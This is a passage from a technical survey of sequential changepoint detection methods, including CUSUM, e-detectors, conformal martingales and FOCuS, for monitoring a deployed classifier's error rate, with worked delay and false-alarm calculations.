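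Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, found a detector whose delay, by his own averaged measure, exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks to zero as γ grows. It is a Shiryaev–Roberts detector whose starting value is drawn at random from the distribution that R_t settles into after a long time without a change or an alarm. The ordinary version starts from zero, which makes it slower to detect a change at the very beginning, and the random start removes this disadvantage.

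Tartakovsky, Pollak and Polunchenko (2010) showed in *Third-Order Asymptotic Optimality of the Generalized Shiryaev–Roberts Changepoint Detection Procedures* that a carefully chosen fixed starting value brings the delay as close to the minimum as a random one does, and that the differences between the variants shrink as the run time grows. For the ordinary version, the excess over the minimum stays bounded however large γ becomes. An operator who needs a long run time therefore loses little by choosing any of these detectors.

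### Why the delay grows with the logarithm of the run time

For a large required run time γ, the shortest possible delay by either measure is approximately

log γ / D(q‖p)

The logarithm appears because each observation multiplies the likelihood ratio. After the change, the ratio in the example grows by about 2.1% per observation (a factor of e^0.0207). A run time ten times as long requires a likelihood ratio about ten times as large at the alarm, and at a steady growth rate that increase takes a fixed number of additional observations.

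In Lorden's proof that CUSUM achieves this delay, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky present it, a new test starts at every observation. Each test sums the log-likelihood ratios from its starting point and raises an alarm if the total reaches log γ. Without a change, each test's likelihood ratio keeps a mean of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. Lorden showed that the first alarm from any of these tests then takes at least γ observations on average. Together, the tests are equivalent to CUSUM with threshold log γ. If a change comes, the test that starts with the first changed observation gains D(q‖p) per observation on average, so it needs about log γ / D(q‖p) observations to reach the threshold.

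Proving that no detector can be faster is harder. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove this by dividing time into blocks of length m, slightly shorter than log γ / D(q‖p). If the expected run time is at least γ, then in some block the chance of a false alarm, given none earlier, must be at most m/γ. Otherwise alarms would come too often for the expected run time to reach γ.

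Now suppose the change comes at the start of that block. If the evidence for q gathered in the block is at most c, the change multiplies the probability of an alarm there by at most e^c. The block is so short that the evidence rarely reaches log γ, so e^c is typically well below γ. For large γ, the chance of an alarm within the block is then close to zero, and the delay is almost certain to exceed m. The argument covers every detector that processes observations in order, whatever statistic it computes, and Ram and Ramdas extend it to unknown distributions.

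The least possible mean delay is also logarithmic when the limit on false alarms is a probability rather than a mean run time. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, who required the chance of a false alarm to be at most α in every block of a given length. For small α, the least possible mean delay is then about log(1/α) / D(q‖p), multiplied by the probability that no false alarm comes before the change.

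### Delays in the error-rate example

With a divergence of 0.0207, the formula gives delays of about 335, 446 and 558 observations for required run times of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds log 10 / 0.0207, or about 111 observations, to the delay. These figures are first-order approximations. Their relative error approaches zero as the run time grows, but it can be large at run times operators use.

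Wang and Xie show that CUSUM with threshold b has a run time of approximately e^b times a constant that depends on p and q. Setting b = log 10,000 = 9.21 guarantees a run time of at least 10,000, but the actual run time in this example is more than half a million. An operator who wants a run time of 10,000 can set b to about 5 and detect changes faster.

Treating the sum as if it moved in very small steps gives closer estimates:

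- run time ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / D(p‖q)
- delay ≈ (b − 1 + e^(−b)) / D(q‖p)

The last column of the table uses these two formulas, with b chosen to give the required run time.

| Error rate after the change | D(q‖p) | Required run time | First-order delay | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0207 | 1,000 | 335 | 101 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 10,000 | 446 | 201 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 100,000 | 558 | 311 |
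| 20% | 0.1398 | 10,000 | 66 | 42 |
| 6% | 0.00099 | 10,000 | 9,284 | 1,650 |

The first-order delays are much too long, but they grow by about the right amount as false alarms become rarer. They increase by 111 observations for each tenfold increase in the run time before a false alarm. In the closer estimates, the first tenfold increase adds 100 observations and the second adds 110.

The number of observations needed to detect a change depends far more on the size of the change than on the required run time. A rise to 20% is three times as large as a rise to 10%, but each observation provides almost seven times as much evidence. For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Detecting a rise of one percentage point therefore takes about 1,650 observations, even when both error rates are known exactly.

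These delays are measured in labelled predictions. If a pathologist checks 20 images a day, a run time of 10,000 means one false alarm in 500 days. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about ten days, and detecting a rise to 6% takes nearly three months. No detector can substantially shorten these detection times if it uses only the individual errors and keeps the same false-alarm rate.

### Tuning to the wrong error rate

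CUSUM needs an assumed distribution after the change, which may be wrong. If the designer assumes r when the data really follow q, Wu and Yang show that the guarantee on the run time survives. The likelihood ratio of r to p still has mean 1 before the change, whatever r is. The average evidence per observation after the change, however, falls to

D(q‖p) − D(q‖r)

Suppose the designer tunes CUSUM to detect a rise in the error rate to 10%, but the rate rises to 20%. Each observation then adds 0.095 nats of evidence on average, instead of the 0.140 it would add if CUSUM were tuned to 20%. If the mean time to a false alarm is 10,000 observations, the first-order detection delay increases from 66 to 97 observations, which is still short.

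The opposite mistake is more serious. If the designer tunes CUSUM to 20% and the error rate rises only to 10%, the average evidence is −0.016 nats. The sum tends to fall after the change, just as it did before, and it reaches the threshold only when errors cluster. At a run time of 10,000, the threshold is low enough that this happens fairly soon, with a mean delay of about 290 observations, compared with 200 for a correctly tuned detector. At a run time of 1,000,000, the mean delay is about 1,000, compared with 420. The gap keeps widening because the delay grows as a power of the run time instead of its logarithm.

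The sum tends to rise when the error rate is above 7.2% for a detector tuned to 10%, and above 11.0% for one tuned to 20%. This favours tuning CUSUM to the smallest change worth detecting, as Wang and Xie suggest. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) generalises the idea to sets of possible distributions. Under certain conditions, the detector with the best worst-case performance is a CUSUM designed for the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. Its detection delay is longer than that of a detector designed for the true pair.

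An error in p is more dangerous because it undermines the guarantee on false alarms. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, note that most detectors for streams of successes and failures assume the rate before the change is known exactly. If a designer estimates the normal error rate as 5% when it is really 6%, and sets CUSUM's threshold for a run time of 10,000, the actual run time is only about 2,300. A mistake of this size is easy to make, because an estimate from 1,000 labelled predictions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

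### Dependent data and gradual change

The classical theorems also assume independent observations. If errors come in clusters, CUSUM counts the same evidence more than once. For example, if images arrived in pairs from the same slide and the classifier was always either right on both or wrong on both, a detector set to average 10,000 images between false alarms would average roughly 1,300.

The logarithmic formula still holds for dependent observations if the designer can model the dependence. In Lai's extension, each likelihood ratio uses the probability of the new observation given all earlier ones. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that CUSUM remains optimal to first order if the average evidence per observation after the change converges to a positive constant and some further conditions hold. This constant replaces the divergence in the formula. The simple update of W_t generally no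 longer works, so Lai proposed searching only a window of recent candidate change points to limit the computation. For hospital images, specifying the conditional probabilities is harder than limiting the computation.

The third assumption is that the change is abrupt. If the error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 10% over 10,000 predictions, a CUSUM tuned to 10% gains no evidence on average until the rate passes 7.2%, after about 4,500 predictions. Most of the delay then comes from this slow start, which the formula leaves out. The slow start also produces fewer extra errors than a sudden jump would, so a delay of the same length does less harm.

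## Proofs when the distributions are unknown

An operator seldom knows what a model's error rate will be after a change, and may know only an upper limit on the rate before the change. Some detectors still have a proven limit on false alarms. The proofs treat the hypothesis that nothing has changed as a set of betting odds, and count the winnings of a gambler who bets against those odds as evidence of change.

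### Evidence as winnings

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a gambler can buy tickets at 1 coin each before each observation. A ticket's payoff depends on the observation, is never negative, and has a mean of at most 1 under every distribution that counts as "no change". The gambler starts with 1 coin and reinvests everything, so the wealth after t observations is the product of t payoffs. No strategy makes this wealth grow on average while nothing has changed.

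Take the classifier whose error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and let x be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. A suitable payoff is

1 + λ(x − 0.05)

where λ, between 0 and 20, sets the size of the bet. At an error rate of 5% the mean payoff is exactly 1, and at any lower rate it is less than 1. With λ = 1.05, an error doubles the wealth and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.947. These are the likelihood ratios of the previous section. Ramdas and colleagues explain why they reappear: when both distributions are known, the likelihood ratio is the bet whose wealth has the highest expected logarithm.

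Wealth of this kind is an e-process, a non-negative quantity E_t for which

E∞[E_τ] ≤ 1

at every stopping time τ, meaning any rule that decides when to stop from the data so far. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every observation without weakening the guarantee. A gambler who plans to stop at 20 coins, for example, reaches them with a probability of at most 1/20, because otherwise the mean wealth on stopping would exceed 1.

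### Starting a new bet at every observation

A single bet from the first day detects late changes poorly, for the same reason as a sum of evidence that is never reset: the gambler must first win back everything lost before the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by giving the gambler a new coin before every observation and starting a separate bet with it. The detector adds up the wealth of all these bets and raises an alarm when the total, M_t, reaches a threshold A. If all bets use the same λ, the update is

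M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λ(x_t − 0.05))

With λ = 1.05 this is the Shiryaev–Roberts detector. In general, Shin and colleagues call M an e-detector if E∞[M_τ] ≤ E∞[τ] at every stopping time τ, which means that the gambler's mean wealth never exceeds the mean number of coins received.

Both false-alarm guarantees follow in a line each. Let T be the time of the first alarm. The total is at least A at that moment, so

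A ≤ E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T]

and the expected run time is at least A. (If the detector might never raise an alarm, the expected run time is infinite and the bound holds anyway.) Now suppose the gambler stops at the alarm or after m observations, whichever comes first. By then the gambler has received at most m coins, so

A · P∞(T ≤ m) ≤ E∞[M_{min(T,m)}] ≤ m

The chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is therefore at most m/A. With A = 10,000, it is at most 10% over the first 1,000 observations.

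Neither step uses the distribution after the change or requires independent observations. The proof requires only that the chance of the next prediction being wrong, given everything observed so far, is at most 5%. This chance may vary from day to day within that limit.

Shin and colleagues also define a version that takes the largest bet instead of the sum, as CUSUM does. The same threshold is valid for this version but can be very conservative. In the extreme case where the gambler never bets and keeps every coin, the sum equals t and reaches A after exactly A observations, while the maximum stays at 1 forever. In the error-rate example, CUSUM far exceeded its guaranteed run time of 10,000. The sum with λ = 1.05 stays much closer to that target. One error can at most double the total, so M_T is below 20,002, and at an error rate of exactly 5% the expected run time is between 10,000 and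 about 20,000.

### The size of the bet

After a change, the number of predictions the detector needs is roughly log A divided by the mean logarithm of the payoff. For A = 10,000 and a rise to 10%, this gives 446 predictions with λ = 1.05 and 573 with the more conservative λ = 0.5.

A bet can also be too large. With λ = 4, the mean payoff after the rise is 1.2, so the expected wealth of each bet grows. But an error multiplies the wealth by 4.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8, so ten predictions with one error multiply it by 4.8 × 0.8⁹, or 0.64. The high mean comes from rare runs with unusually many errors, while the wealth of a typical bet shrinks. A CUSUM tuned to too large a change has the same fault, since λ = 4 is the best bet for a rise to 24%. The delay grows roughly as A to the power 0.27, so each hundredfold increase in A eventually more than triples it.

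A gambler who doesn't know how large the rise will be can divide each coin among several bets. Any fixed mixture of e-detectors is an e-detector, so the false-alarm guarantees still hold. With three equal shares, the total reaches A no later than the best of the three bets would reach 3A on its own. The extra delay is at most log 3 divided by that bet's growth rate. The table gives these first-order delays for A = 10,000.

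| Bet | Error rate rises to 8% | Rises to 10% | Rises to 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 1,180 | 573 | 124 |
| λ = 1.05 | 1,610 | 446 | 74 |
| λ = 4 | Power of A | Power of A | 45 |
| Equal mixture of the three | 1,320 | 499 | 50 |

The mixture is never the fastest, but it is within about 12% of the best bet in every column. Practical mixtures contain more bets. Shin and colleagues applied their detector to the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that the team's chance of winning was at most 49% before the change and looked for a rise to at least 51%, with a target run time of 1,000 games. Their algorithm chose 69 bets, and the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. When they used the points difference in each game instead, the sum raised an alarm in March 2015, while the maximum,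 with the same threshold, did so only in February 2016. One team's history is weak evidence about false alarms, but it illustrates how much the conservative threshold delays detection by the maximum.

Simulations give a fairer comparison. Shin and colleagues let the chance of a 1 rise from 0.5 to 0.6, aimed for a run time of 500, and repeated each case 5,000 times. A CUSUM given the new rate, with its threshold tuned by simulation, had a worst mean delay of 91 observations. The worst mean delay was 124 for a generalised likelihood ratio detector, which estimates the new rate from the data and whose threshold was also tuned. The sum of bets used the untuned threshold of 500 and was given only a range for the new rate, from 0.51 to 0.99. Its delays were competitive throughout, and for late changes they were shorter than those of the CUSUM. This is consistent with the optimality of CUSUM, which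 concerns the worst change point.

### How fast any detector can be

The minimum delay of the previous section was log γ / D(q‖p), where γ is the required run time. If many distributions count as normal, Ram and Ramdas prove that the relevant p is the one closest to q:

log γ / inf_p D(q‖p)

The infimum is over all distributions that count as "no change". For large γ, a detector that must meet its false-alarm guarantee for all of them can detect a change no faster than one built for the hardest of them.

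They also construct a detector that attains this bound when observations lie between 0 and 1 and "no change" means a mean of at most m. It is an e-detector that mixes infinitely many values of λ, spread densely over the permitted range. Such a mixture works because the smallest divergence equals the growth rate of the best bet:

inf_p D(q‖p) = max_λ E_q[ log(1 + λ(x − m)) ]

The mixture includes a λ as close to the best as one likes. That λ may have only a small weight w, which adds log(1/w) to the evidence required. This addition is negligible once log γ is large, but it may not be at the run times operators use.

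The result covers any loss between 0 and 1, not only simple errors, and detection can be much faster when the losses vary little. Saha and Ramdas tested a universal bet of this kind on means that had risen from 0.3 to 0.5. They started it on the changed data and counted observations until the wealth reached 100,000. The median was 153 when each observation was either 0 or 1, and 27 when each was 0.45 or 0.55. The detector does not need the variance in advance, because the mixture includes large bets that increase the wealth only when the data vary little.

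Saha and Ramdas also remove the remaining assumption, a known limit on the mean before the change. For every candidate baseline, such as a normal error rate of 3%, 5% or 8%, a gambler plays a separate game with new bets at every observation. The detector raises an alarm only when the total has reached A in every game. Since the true baseline is one of the candidates, the earlier proof applies to its game, and the other games can only delay the alarm.

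The drawback is slower detection. If the error rate has risen to 10%, only data from before the change can rule out the possibility that it was always 10%, so the detector needs a long normal period first. In simulations with normally distributed data, Saha and Ramdas placed the change after 500 observations and set A to 1,000. For a rise of one standard deviation, the mean delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an older method based on confidence intervals and a first-order minimum of 13.8. Detection was much slower relative to the minimum when the mean of 0/1 data rose from 0.3 to 0.5 with A = 100,000. A simplified version that started only two bets had a median delay of 314 observations, compared with a first-order minimum of 132, even though about 3,500 normal observations came before the change.

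### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales require even less knowledge, because the bets depend only on ranks. The operator chooses a score for each observation, such as the model's loss, and the detector computes the share of scores so far that lie below the newest one, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. The gambler bets against that uniformity with a payoff curve f(u), where u is the share and f averages 1 over the interval. If f(u) = u + 0.5, a loss higher than 98% of earlier ones multiplies the gambler's money by 1.48, and a loss higher than 10% of them multiplies it by 0.60.

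The false-alarm guarantee is extremely general, but *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the standard detectors of this type can be very slow to detect a change. In one of its examples, a single bet runs from the first observation. Before the change, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.041 per observation, and no observation can raise it by more than 0.459. Making up this loss after the change therefore takes at least about 9% as many observations as came before it. If the change comes after a million observations, the delay is at least about 90,000 observations.

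Mixing several bets does not solve this problem by itself, and neither does the usual form of restarting, which divides current wealth by wealth at an earlier time. By the time of a late change, nearly all the money is in whichever bet lost least under normal conditions, and that may be the wrong bet for the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead start a new mixture at every observation, with the coin divided as it was originally. They also let the detector learn its score from the data. For a required run time γ, their detector's delay is then about log γ / D(q‖p), so for late changes it matches, to first order, the delay of a detector that knows both distributions. In a simulation with a 5% limit on the false-alarm probability and a fixed score, restarting this way cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest change they tried.

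The theorem requires the number of observations before the change to grow. Each new score is added to the set that later scores are ranked against, so if the change comes early, most of that set soon comes from the changed distribution and the ranks look uniform again. A detector that misses an early change at first may therefore never find it.

Harmless changes also affect the ranks. Suppose 10% of the stored tissue images are dark, the classifier's loss tends to be higher on dark images, and a new scanner makes half of the images dark. High ranks become common even if the classifier is as good as before on each kind of image. *WATCH* (Prinster et al., 2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs by weighting each stored score in proportion to how much more common its input has become. Here a dark image would count five times and a pale one 0.56 times, which restores uniform ranks as long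 as the relation between image and label is unchanged. If that relation changes, the weighted ranks become uneven and the gambler profits. An extreme shift, to inputs unlike any in the stored data, also leads to an alarm because there are no similar stored scores to reweight. The guarantee depends on the weights, however, which the operator has to estimate from the new inputs.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

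Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid the problem of harmless changes by testing the error rate directly. Their method sets a threshold by adding the operator's tolerance to an upper confidence limit for the model's original error rate. It then maintains a lower confidence limit for the error rate on live data, valid at all times simultaneously, and raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the threshold.

For example, if a classifier made 50 errors on 1,000 stored examples, a 95% upper limit for its original error rate is about 6.3%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the monitor must show that the live rate exceeds 8.3%, so 0.083 replaces 0.05 in the bet's payoff. Raising an alarm at 20 coins corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, on top of the 5% chance that the upper limit was wrong. A well-chosen bet needs about 45 labelled predictions to reach 20 coins if the live rate is 20% from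 the start, and about 1,700 if it is 10%. A tolerance therefore makes the monitor much slower to detect changes that only just exceed it, which is often what the operator wants.

When the distribution keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee covers the average error rate since monitoring began, which responds slowly. If the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 predictions and then jumps to 10%, the average takes more than 19,000 further predictions to pass 8.3%. An e-detector with the same limit avoids this wait because it keeps starting new bets, but it guarantees a long average time before a false alarm rather than a small chance of ever raising one.

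*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends the approach to streams without labels. A second model, trained on labelled examples, predicts the deployed model's error on each new input, and the sequential test uses these predictions in place of the true errors. In experiments with changes in the inputs, changes in the frequency of labels, and natural differences between places and over time, the method had high power and controlled false alarms.

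How well this works elsewhere depends on whether the second model remains reliable after the change. Suppose it flags 60% of errors and 3% of correct predictions. When the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the share of flagged predictions rises from 5.85% to 8.7%. Because each flag carries less information than a label, the first-order delay at a run time of 10,000 increases from 446 to about 1,400. If instead the error rate stays at 5% but a new scanner makes the second model flag 6% of correct predictions, the flagged share is also 8.7%. No test that uses only the flags can distinguish the two cases, so the guarantee requires assuming that the second one does not happen. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of assumption hard to check.

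### Run time or false-alarm probability

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, while an e-detector limits only how often false alarms occur. Shin and colleagues point out that a small modification gives an e-detector the first guarantee. The operator divides a single coin among all possible starting times instead of giving the gambler a new coin for every observation. The total wealth then has a mean of at most 1, however long the monitor runs, so if the alarm threshold is 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

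The shares must shrink over time for their sum to stay finite, so a bet that starts late has little money. Saha and Ramdas use shares proportional to 1/(s(1 + log s)²) for the bet that starts at observation s. A change after s observations then requires additional evidence of about log s + 2 log(1 + log s). For the rise from 5% to 10% with λ = 1.05, the first-order delays are:

| Change comes after | Expected run time of at least 10,000 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
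|---|---|---|
| 100 predictions | 446 | 560 |
| 10,000 predictions | 446 | 840 |
| 1,000,000 predictions | 446 | 1,100 |

In a million predictions at the normal rate, the detector in the middle column would raise between 50 and 100 false alarms if the operator restarted it after each one. The other detector would most likely raise none. An operator who must investigate every alarm by hand may prefer it despite its delay of 1,100 predictions.

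A better choice of shares can't avoid the logarithmic increase in delay. Saha and Ramdas prove that any detector with a limited false-alarm probability must have this increase, to first order, if it is to detect changes reliably at every point up to a distant horizon. The worst-case delay over all possible change points is therefore infinite.

If the baseline is unknown as well, early changes can be impossible to detect reliably. Suppose the normal error rate could be either 5% or 10%, and the operator allows a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. By another of their theorems, a rise from 5% to 10% after the first 100 predictions has at most a 51% chance of triggering an alarm, however long the monitor runs. The data after the change are consistent with a constant 10% error rate, and the first 100 predictions are too few to rule that out. A large labelled reference set from before deployment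 solves this problem.

### Which changes can be detected at all

Some changes remain undetectable however much normal data the operator has. Ramdas characterises them for independent observations. Suppose a detector must have an expected run time of at least γ and, for every m, a chance of at most m/γ of a false alarm within m observations. It can find every change in a given class, with a delay that grows no faster than log γ, if and only if every changed distribution makes at least one event on a single list more likely than any normal distribution does. Each event on the list must be defined on a block of finitely many observations.

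The error-rate example satisfies this condition with a single event, "the prediction is wrong", whose probability is at most 5% before the change and higher after it. A rise in the mean of a loss with no upper or lower bound does not satisfy it. Mixing an extremely low value into any changed distribution with a tiny probability can return the mean to its normal level, while samples of any practical size look the same as they did without that value. No event on a finite block can therefore separate distributions with a raised mean from those with a normal mean, so an operator who monitors a mean has to assume some bound on the values or their variability.

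This result depends on the limit on early false alarms. Ramdas constructs a case in which the evidence for a change cannot grow, yet a detector finds the change within two observations and has an expected run time between γ and γ + 2 under every normal distribution. Such a detector must break the m/γ limit. It raises early false alarms too often, and a few very long runs keep its expected run time above γ.

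### Loose bounds and broken assumptions

The guaranteed run time is a lower bound, and the actual run time can be much longer. If the operator allows for an error rate of 5% but the model's normal rate is 3%, every bet loses money on average before the change. With λ = 1.05, the run time then grows roughly as A to the power 2.2, so a tenfold increase in A makes it about 165 times as long. The longer run time comes with lower power. By the first-order formula, detecting a rise to 10% still takes about 446 predictions, whereas a detector built for a baseline of 3% could detect it in about 174 at a run time of 10,000.

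Ramdas shows that adding a random clock, independent of the data, to an e-detector can keep its run time within a few percent of the target under every normal distribution, with the same first-order delay. This makes the false-alarm rate predictable, which Cobb and colleagues want from a detector, but the clock's alarms carry no information about the model. To regain the lost power, the operator needs a better estimate of the baseline, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low.

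Dependence between errors can also invalidate the guarantee. The bets on errors don't require independence, but they require the chance of an error, given the past, to stay at or below 5%. Clustered errors violate this even if the long-run rate is exactly 5%. In the earlier example of paired images from the same slide, an error on the first image makes an error on the second certain, and the gambler doubles the wealth without any change in the model. Betting once per slide, with x as the share of its images that the classifier got wrong, restores the guarantee if the slides themselves are independent. The first-order delay is then 446 slides, or 892 images. For 0/1 data, Saha and Ramdas offer a detector that allows the chance of an error to depend on whether the previous prediction was wrong.

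Conformal martingales are more easily set off by harmless patterns, because they test for exchangeability, which rules out any pattern in the order of the data. Busy mornings, seasonal illnesses and runs of images from one patient all violate it, and a betting strategy that exploits such a pattern can make the martingale grow large while the model works as well as ever. On real streams, these martingales can therefore keep raising alarms that are statistically justified but of no use to the operator.

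## Computing cost per observation

CUSUM and a bet with one fixed λ each update a single running total, so a new observation costs only a few arithmetic operations. They owe this speed to an assumption about the size of the change. An operator who doesn't want to make one can test every possible size and every possible change point. This is the generalised likelihood ratio test, whose statistic after t observations is

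G_t = max_{s ≤ t} max_θ Σ_{i=s}^{t} log( q_θ(Z_i) / p(Z_i) )

Here s is a candidate for the first changed observation, and θ ranges over the possible distributions after the change. If the classifier, which has a normal error rate of 5%, makes 12 errors in its latest 100 predictions, the best-fitting new rate is 12%, and the evidence for a rise that began 100 predictions ago is 3.77 nats. The detector repeats this calculation for every other starting point and keeps the largest result.

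The number of starting points grows with the length of the stream. The millionth prediction requires about a million of these calculations, and the first million together require about 500 billion. Wang and Xie point out that the memory needed usually grows in the same way.

### Guessing the size of the change

The shortcut that takes the least computation is to fix θ in advance, which turns the test into CUSUM. A wrong guess can seriously weaken detection, as with the detector tuned to an error rate of 20% when the rate rises only to 10%. Romano, Eckley and colleagues note in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (2021) that when a mean shifts, CUSUM can have almost no power to detect changes less than half the assumed size.

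A designer can run a grid of CUSUMs, each with a different guess at the size of the change. Romano and colleagues compared grids with the full test on simulated data, with every threshold set for a run time of one million observations. When the true change matched one of ten guesses, the grid detected it slightly faster than the full test because it could use a lower threshold. When the change fell between the guesses, and especially outside their range, the grid could be much slower. With 20 guesses the differences were small, so a modest grid is nearly as fast as the full test if the designer knows roughly how large the change may be.

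Adaptive CUSUM estimates the new distribution from the most recent observations instead of guessing it. For many standard distributions, it still takes constant time per observation. Wang and Xie explain that estimating the new distribution takes less data than proving that a change has happened. For a required run time γ, the memory adaptive CUSUM needs can therefore grow with the square root of log γ, whereas a test that uses only the evidence inside a window needs a window proportional to log γ.

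### Limiting the test to a window

The other shortcut is to discard old data. The simplest version counts the errors in the last W predictions and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. The table compares two windows when the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. The run times and mean delays are approximate.

| | Window of 100 | Window of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of errors before and after the rise | 5 and 10 | 25 and 50 |
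| Threshold for a run time of about 12,000 | 13 | 38 |
| Chance that a window of only new data reaches it | 20% | 97% |
| Mean delay | Roughly 250 | Roughly 250 |
| Threshold for a run time of just over a million | 17 | 47 |
| Chance that a window of only new data reaches it | 2% | 69% |
| Mean delay | Roughly 1,200 | Roughly 500 |

With the short window, both thresholds lie above the mean count after the rise, so an alarm requires an unusual cluster of errors. At a run time of about 12,000, this matters less than one might expect from the 20%, because the window moves with every prediction and clusters of 13 errors are fairly common at the new rate. At a run time of a million, an alarm requires a cluster of 17, and the mean delay is more than twice that of the long window. CUSUM with the correct rates would need about 420 predictions.

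Long windows are slower to detect severe changes. If the error rate jumps to 60% and the run time is about 12,000, the short window reaches its threshold after about 15 predictions and the long one after about 24.

A better windowed detector applies the likelihood-ratio test to every starting point within the window. Wang and Xie cite a proof that its delay is asymptotically optimal if the window holds at least log γ / D observations, where D is the smallest divergence the operator wants to detect. For a run time γ of 10,000, this means a window of 446 predictions to detect a rise to 10%, but about 9,300 to detect a rise to 6%. The computation per prediction no longer grows with the stream, but it is proportional to the window length, so detecting small changes still takes a lot of computation.

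### Discarding candidates that can never win

FOCuS, an algorithm by Romano and colleagues, runs the full test without examining every starting point. It permanently discards any starting point that could not produce the strongest evidence of a change, whatever data arrive later.

Suppose A, B and C are three successive candidates for the moment when the error rate rose, and C is the present. There were 10 errors in the 100 predictions between A and B, and 7 in the 100 between B and C. Candidates A and B differ only in whether the first 100 predictions count as changed data. Ten errors in 100 are more likely under any new rate between the normal 5% and about 17% than under the normal rate, so A has more evidence than B for these rates. Seven errors in 100 are less likely under any new rate above about 9.5% than under the normal rate, so C has more evidence than B for those rates. Every possible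 new rate falls into at least one of the two ranges, so B is never the best candidate.

Later predictions cannot change this because they add the same evidence to all three candidates, so FOCuS can delete B. In general, when FOCuS looks for a rise, it deletes a candidate if the error rate in the segment after it is no higher than in the segment before it. The surviving candidates divide the stream into segments, each with a higher error rate than the last. On a graph of cumulative errors, these candidates are corners of the curve's lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the curve.

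FOCuS keeps few candidates. Romano and colleagues prove that while nothing has changed, the expected number after n observations is at most log n + 1 for increases, and the same for decreases. After a million observations, this is less than 15 in each direction. Maintaining the list also takes little computation. Each observation adds one candidate, and FOCuS can delete a candidate only once, so it makes at most two comparisons per observation on average in each direction. Most of the remaining computation goes into calculating the evidence for the candidates still on the list.

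The deletions do not alter the test statistic, so FOCuS has the same power as the full test. On an ordinary personal computer, it processed a million observations in less than a second. A direct implementation of the full test was about as fast only for streams of up to 100 observations.

Romano and colleagues also tested a version of FOCuS that tolerates outliers, using records of processor use on Amazon servers in which experts had marked the anomalies. It processed 3,000 observations in about 2 milliseconds, while Numenta HTM, a detector based on a neural network, took 4 minutes. The FOCuS version had higher precision (0.58 versus 0.50) and recall (0.82 versus 0.76). On these data, the network's extra computation brought only slightly earlier detection, and the network raised 13 false alarms, compared with 7 for the FOCuS version.

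### Constant cost and fewer assumptions

*A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward, Romano and colleagues, 2023) extended FOCuS to other kinds of data, including sequences of errors and correct predictions, and removed most of the remaining computation. With each surviving candidate, the algorithm stores a limit on how much more evidence any earlier candidate could have. It adds the newest candidate's limit to that candidate's evidence. If the total is below the alarm threshold, no candidate can have reached the threshold, so the algorithm can skip the others.

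In simulations without a change, the algorithm usually evaluated only one candidate per observation, compared with about 7.4 for the earlier version. For 0/1 data it needed about 15 arithmetic operations per observation, a number that stayed constant over streams of a million observations. This constancy was observed but has not been proved, and memory use still grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. After a change the algorithm evaluates more candidates, but only for the short time until it raises an alarm.

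Both versions assume a particular family of distributions. A detector that assumes normal data, for example, needs a higher threshold when the data contain outliers. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2024) avoids this assumption by choosing M cut-off values from early data. For each cut-off, the detector records whether a new observation lies above or below it, and runs FOCuS on the resulting sequence of zeros and ones. It then monitors both the sum and the maximum of the M statistics. This takes M times as much computation as a single FOCuS detector, but using more than 15 cut-offs brought little improvement.

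All the methods used thresholds set for a run time of 10,000. When the mean of normal data shifted by one standard deviation, the nonparametric detector had a mean delay of 22.3 observations, compared with 22.1 for a FOCuS detector designed for normal data, so it lost almost no power when the normality assumption was correct. When extreme values became more common, its mean delay was 47, while that of the detector designed for normal data exceeded 1,000. A method based on two moving averages was faster for two of the six changes tested, but it also took more than 1,000 observations to detect the change in extreme values.

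All these algorithms monitor one number at a time, because the pruning rule works only for changes in a single parameter. For several streams, an operator can run FOCuS on each and combine the results, but this can lose much of the evidence of a weak, widespread change. Romano and colleagues compared this approach with ocd, which uses a grid of assumed change sizes, on 100 streams with thresholds set for a run time of 5,000. When a moderate change affected five streams and the methods had to estimate the normal means from 500 training observations, the mean delay was 49 observations for FOCuS and 207 for ocd. When the normal means were known and a change of the same total size was spread over all 100 streams, ocd was faster, with a mean delay of 64 observations compared with 130 for FOCuS.

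### Updating a comparison of whole distributions

Detectors for images and text often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead. It depends on a similarity function k, which can be close to 1 for similar observations and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. Its square is

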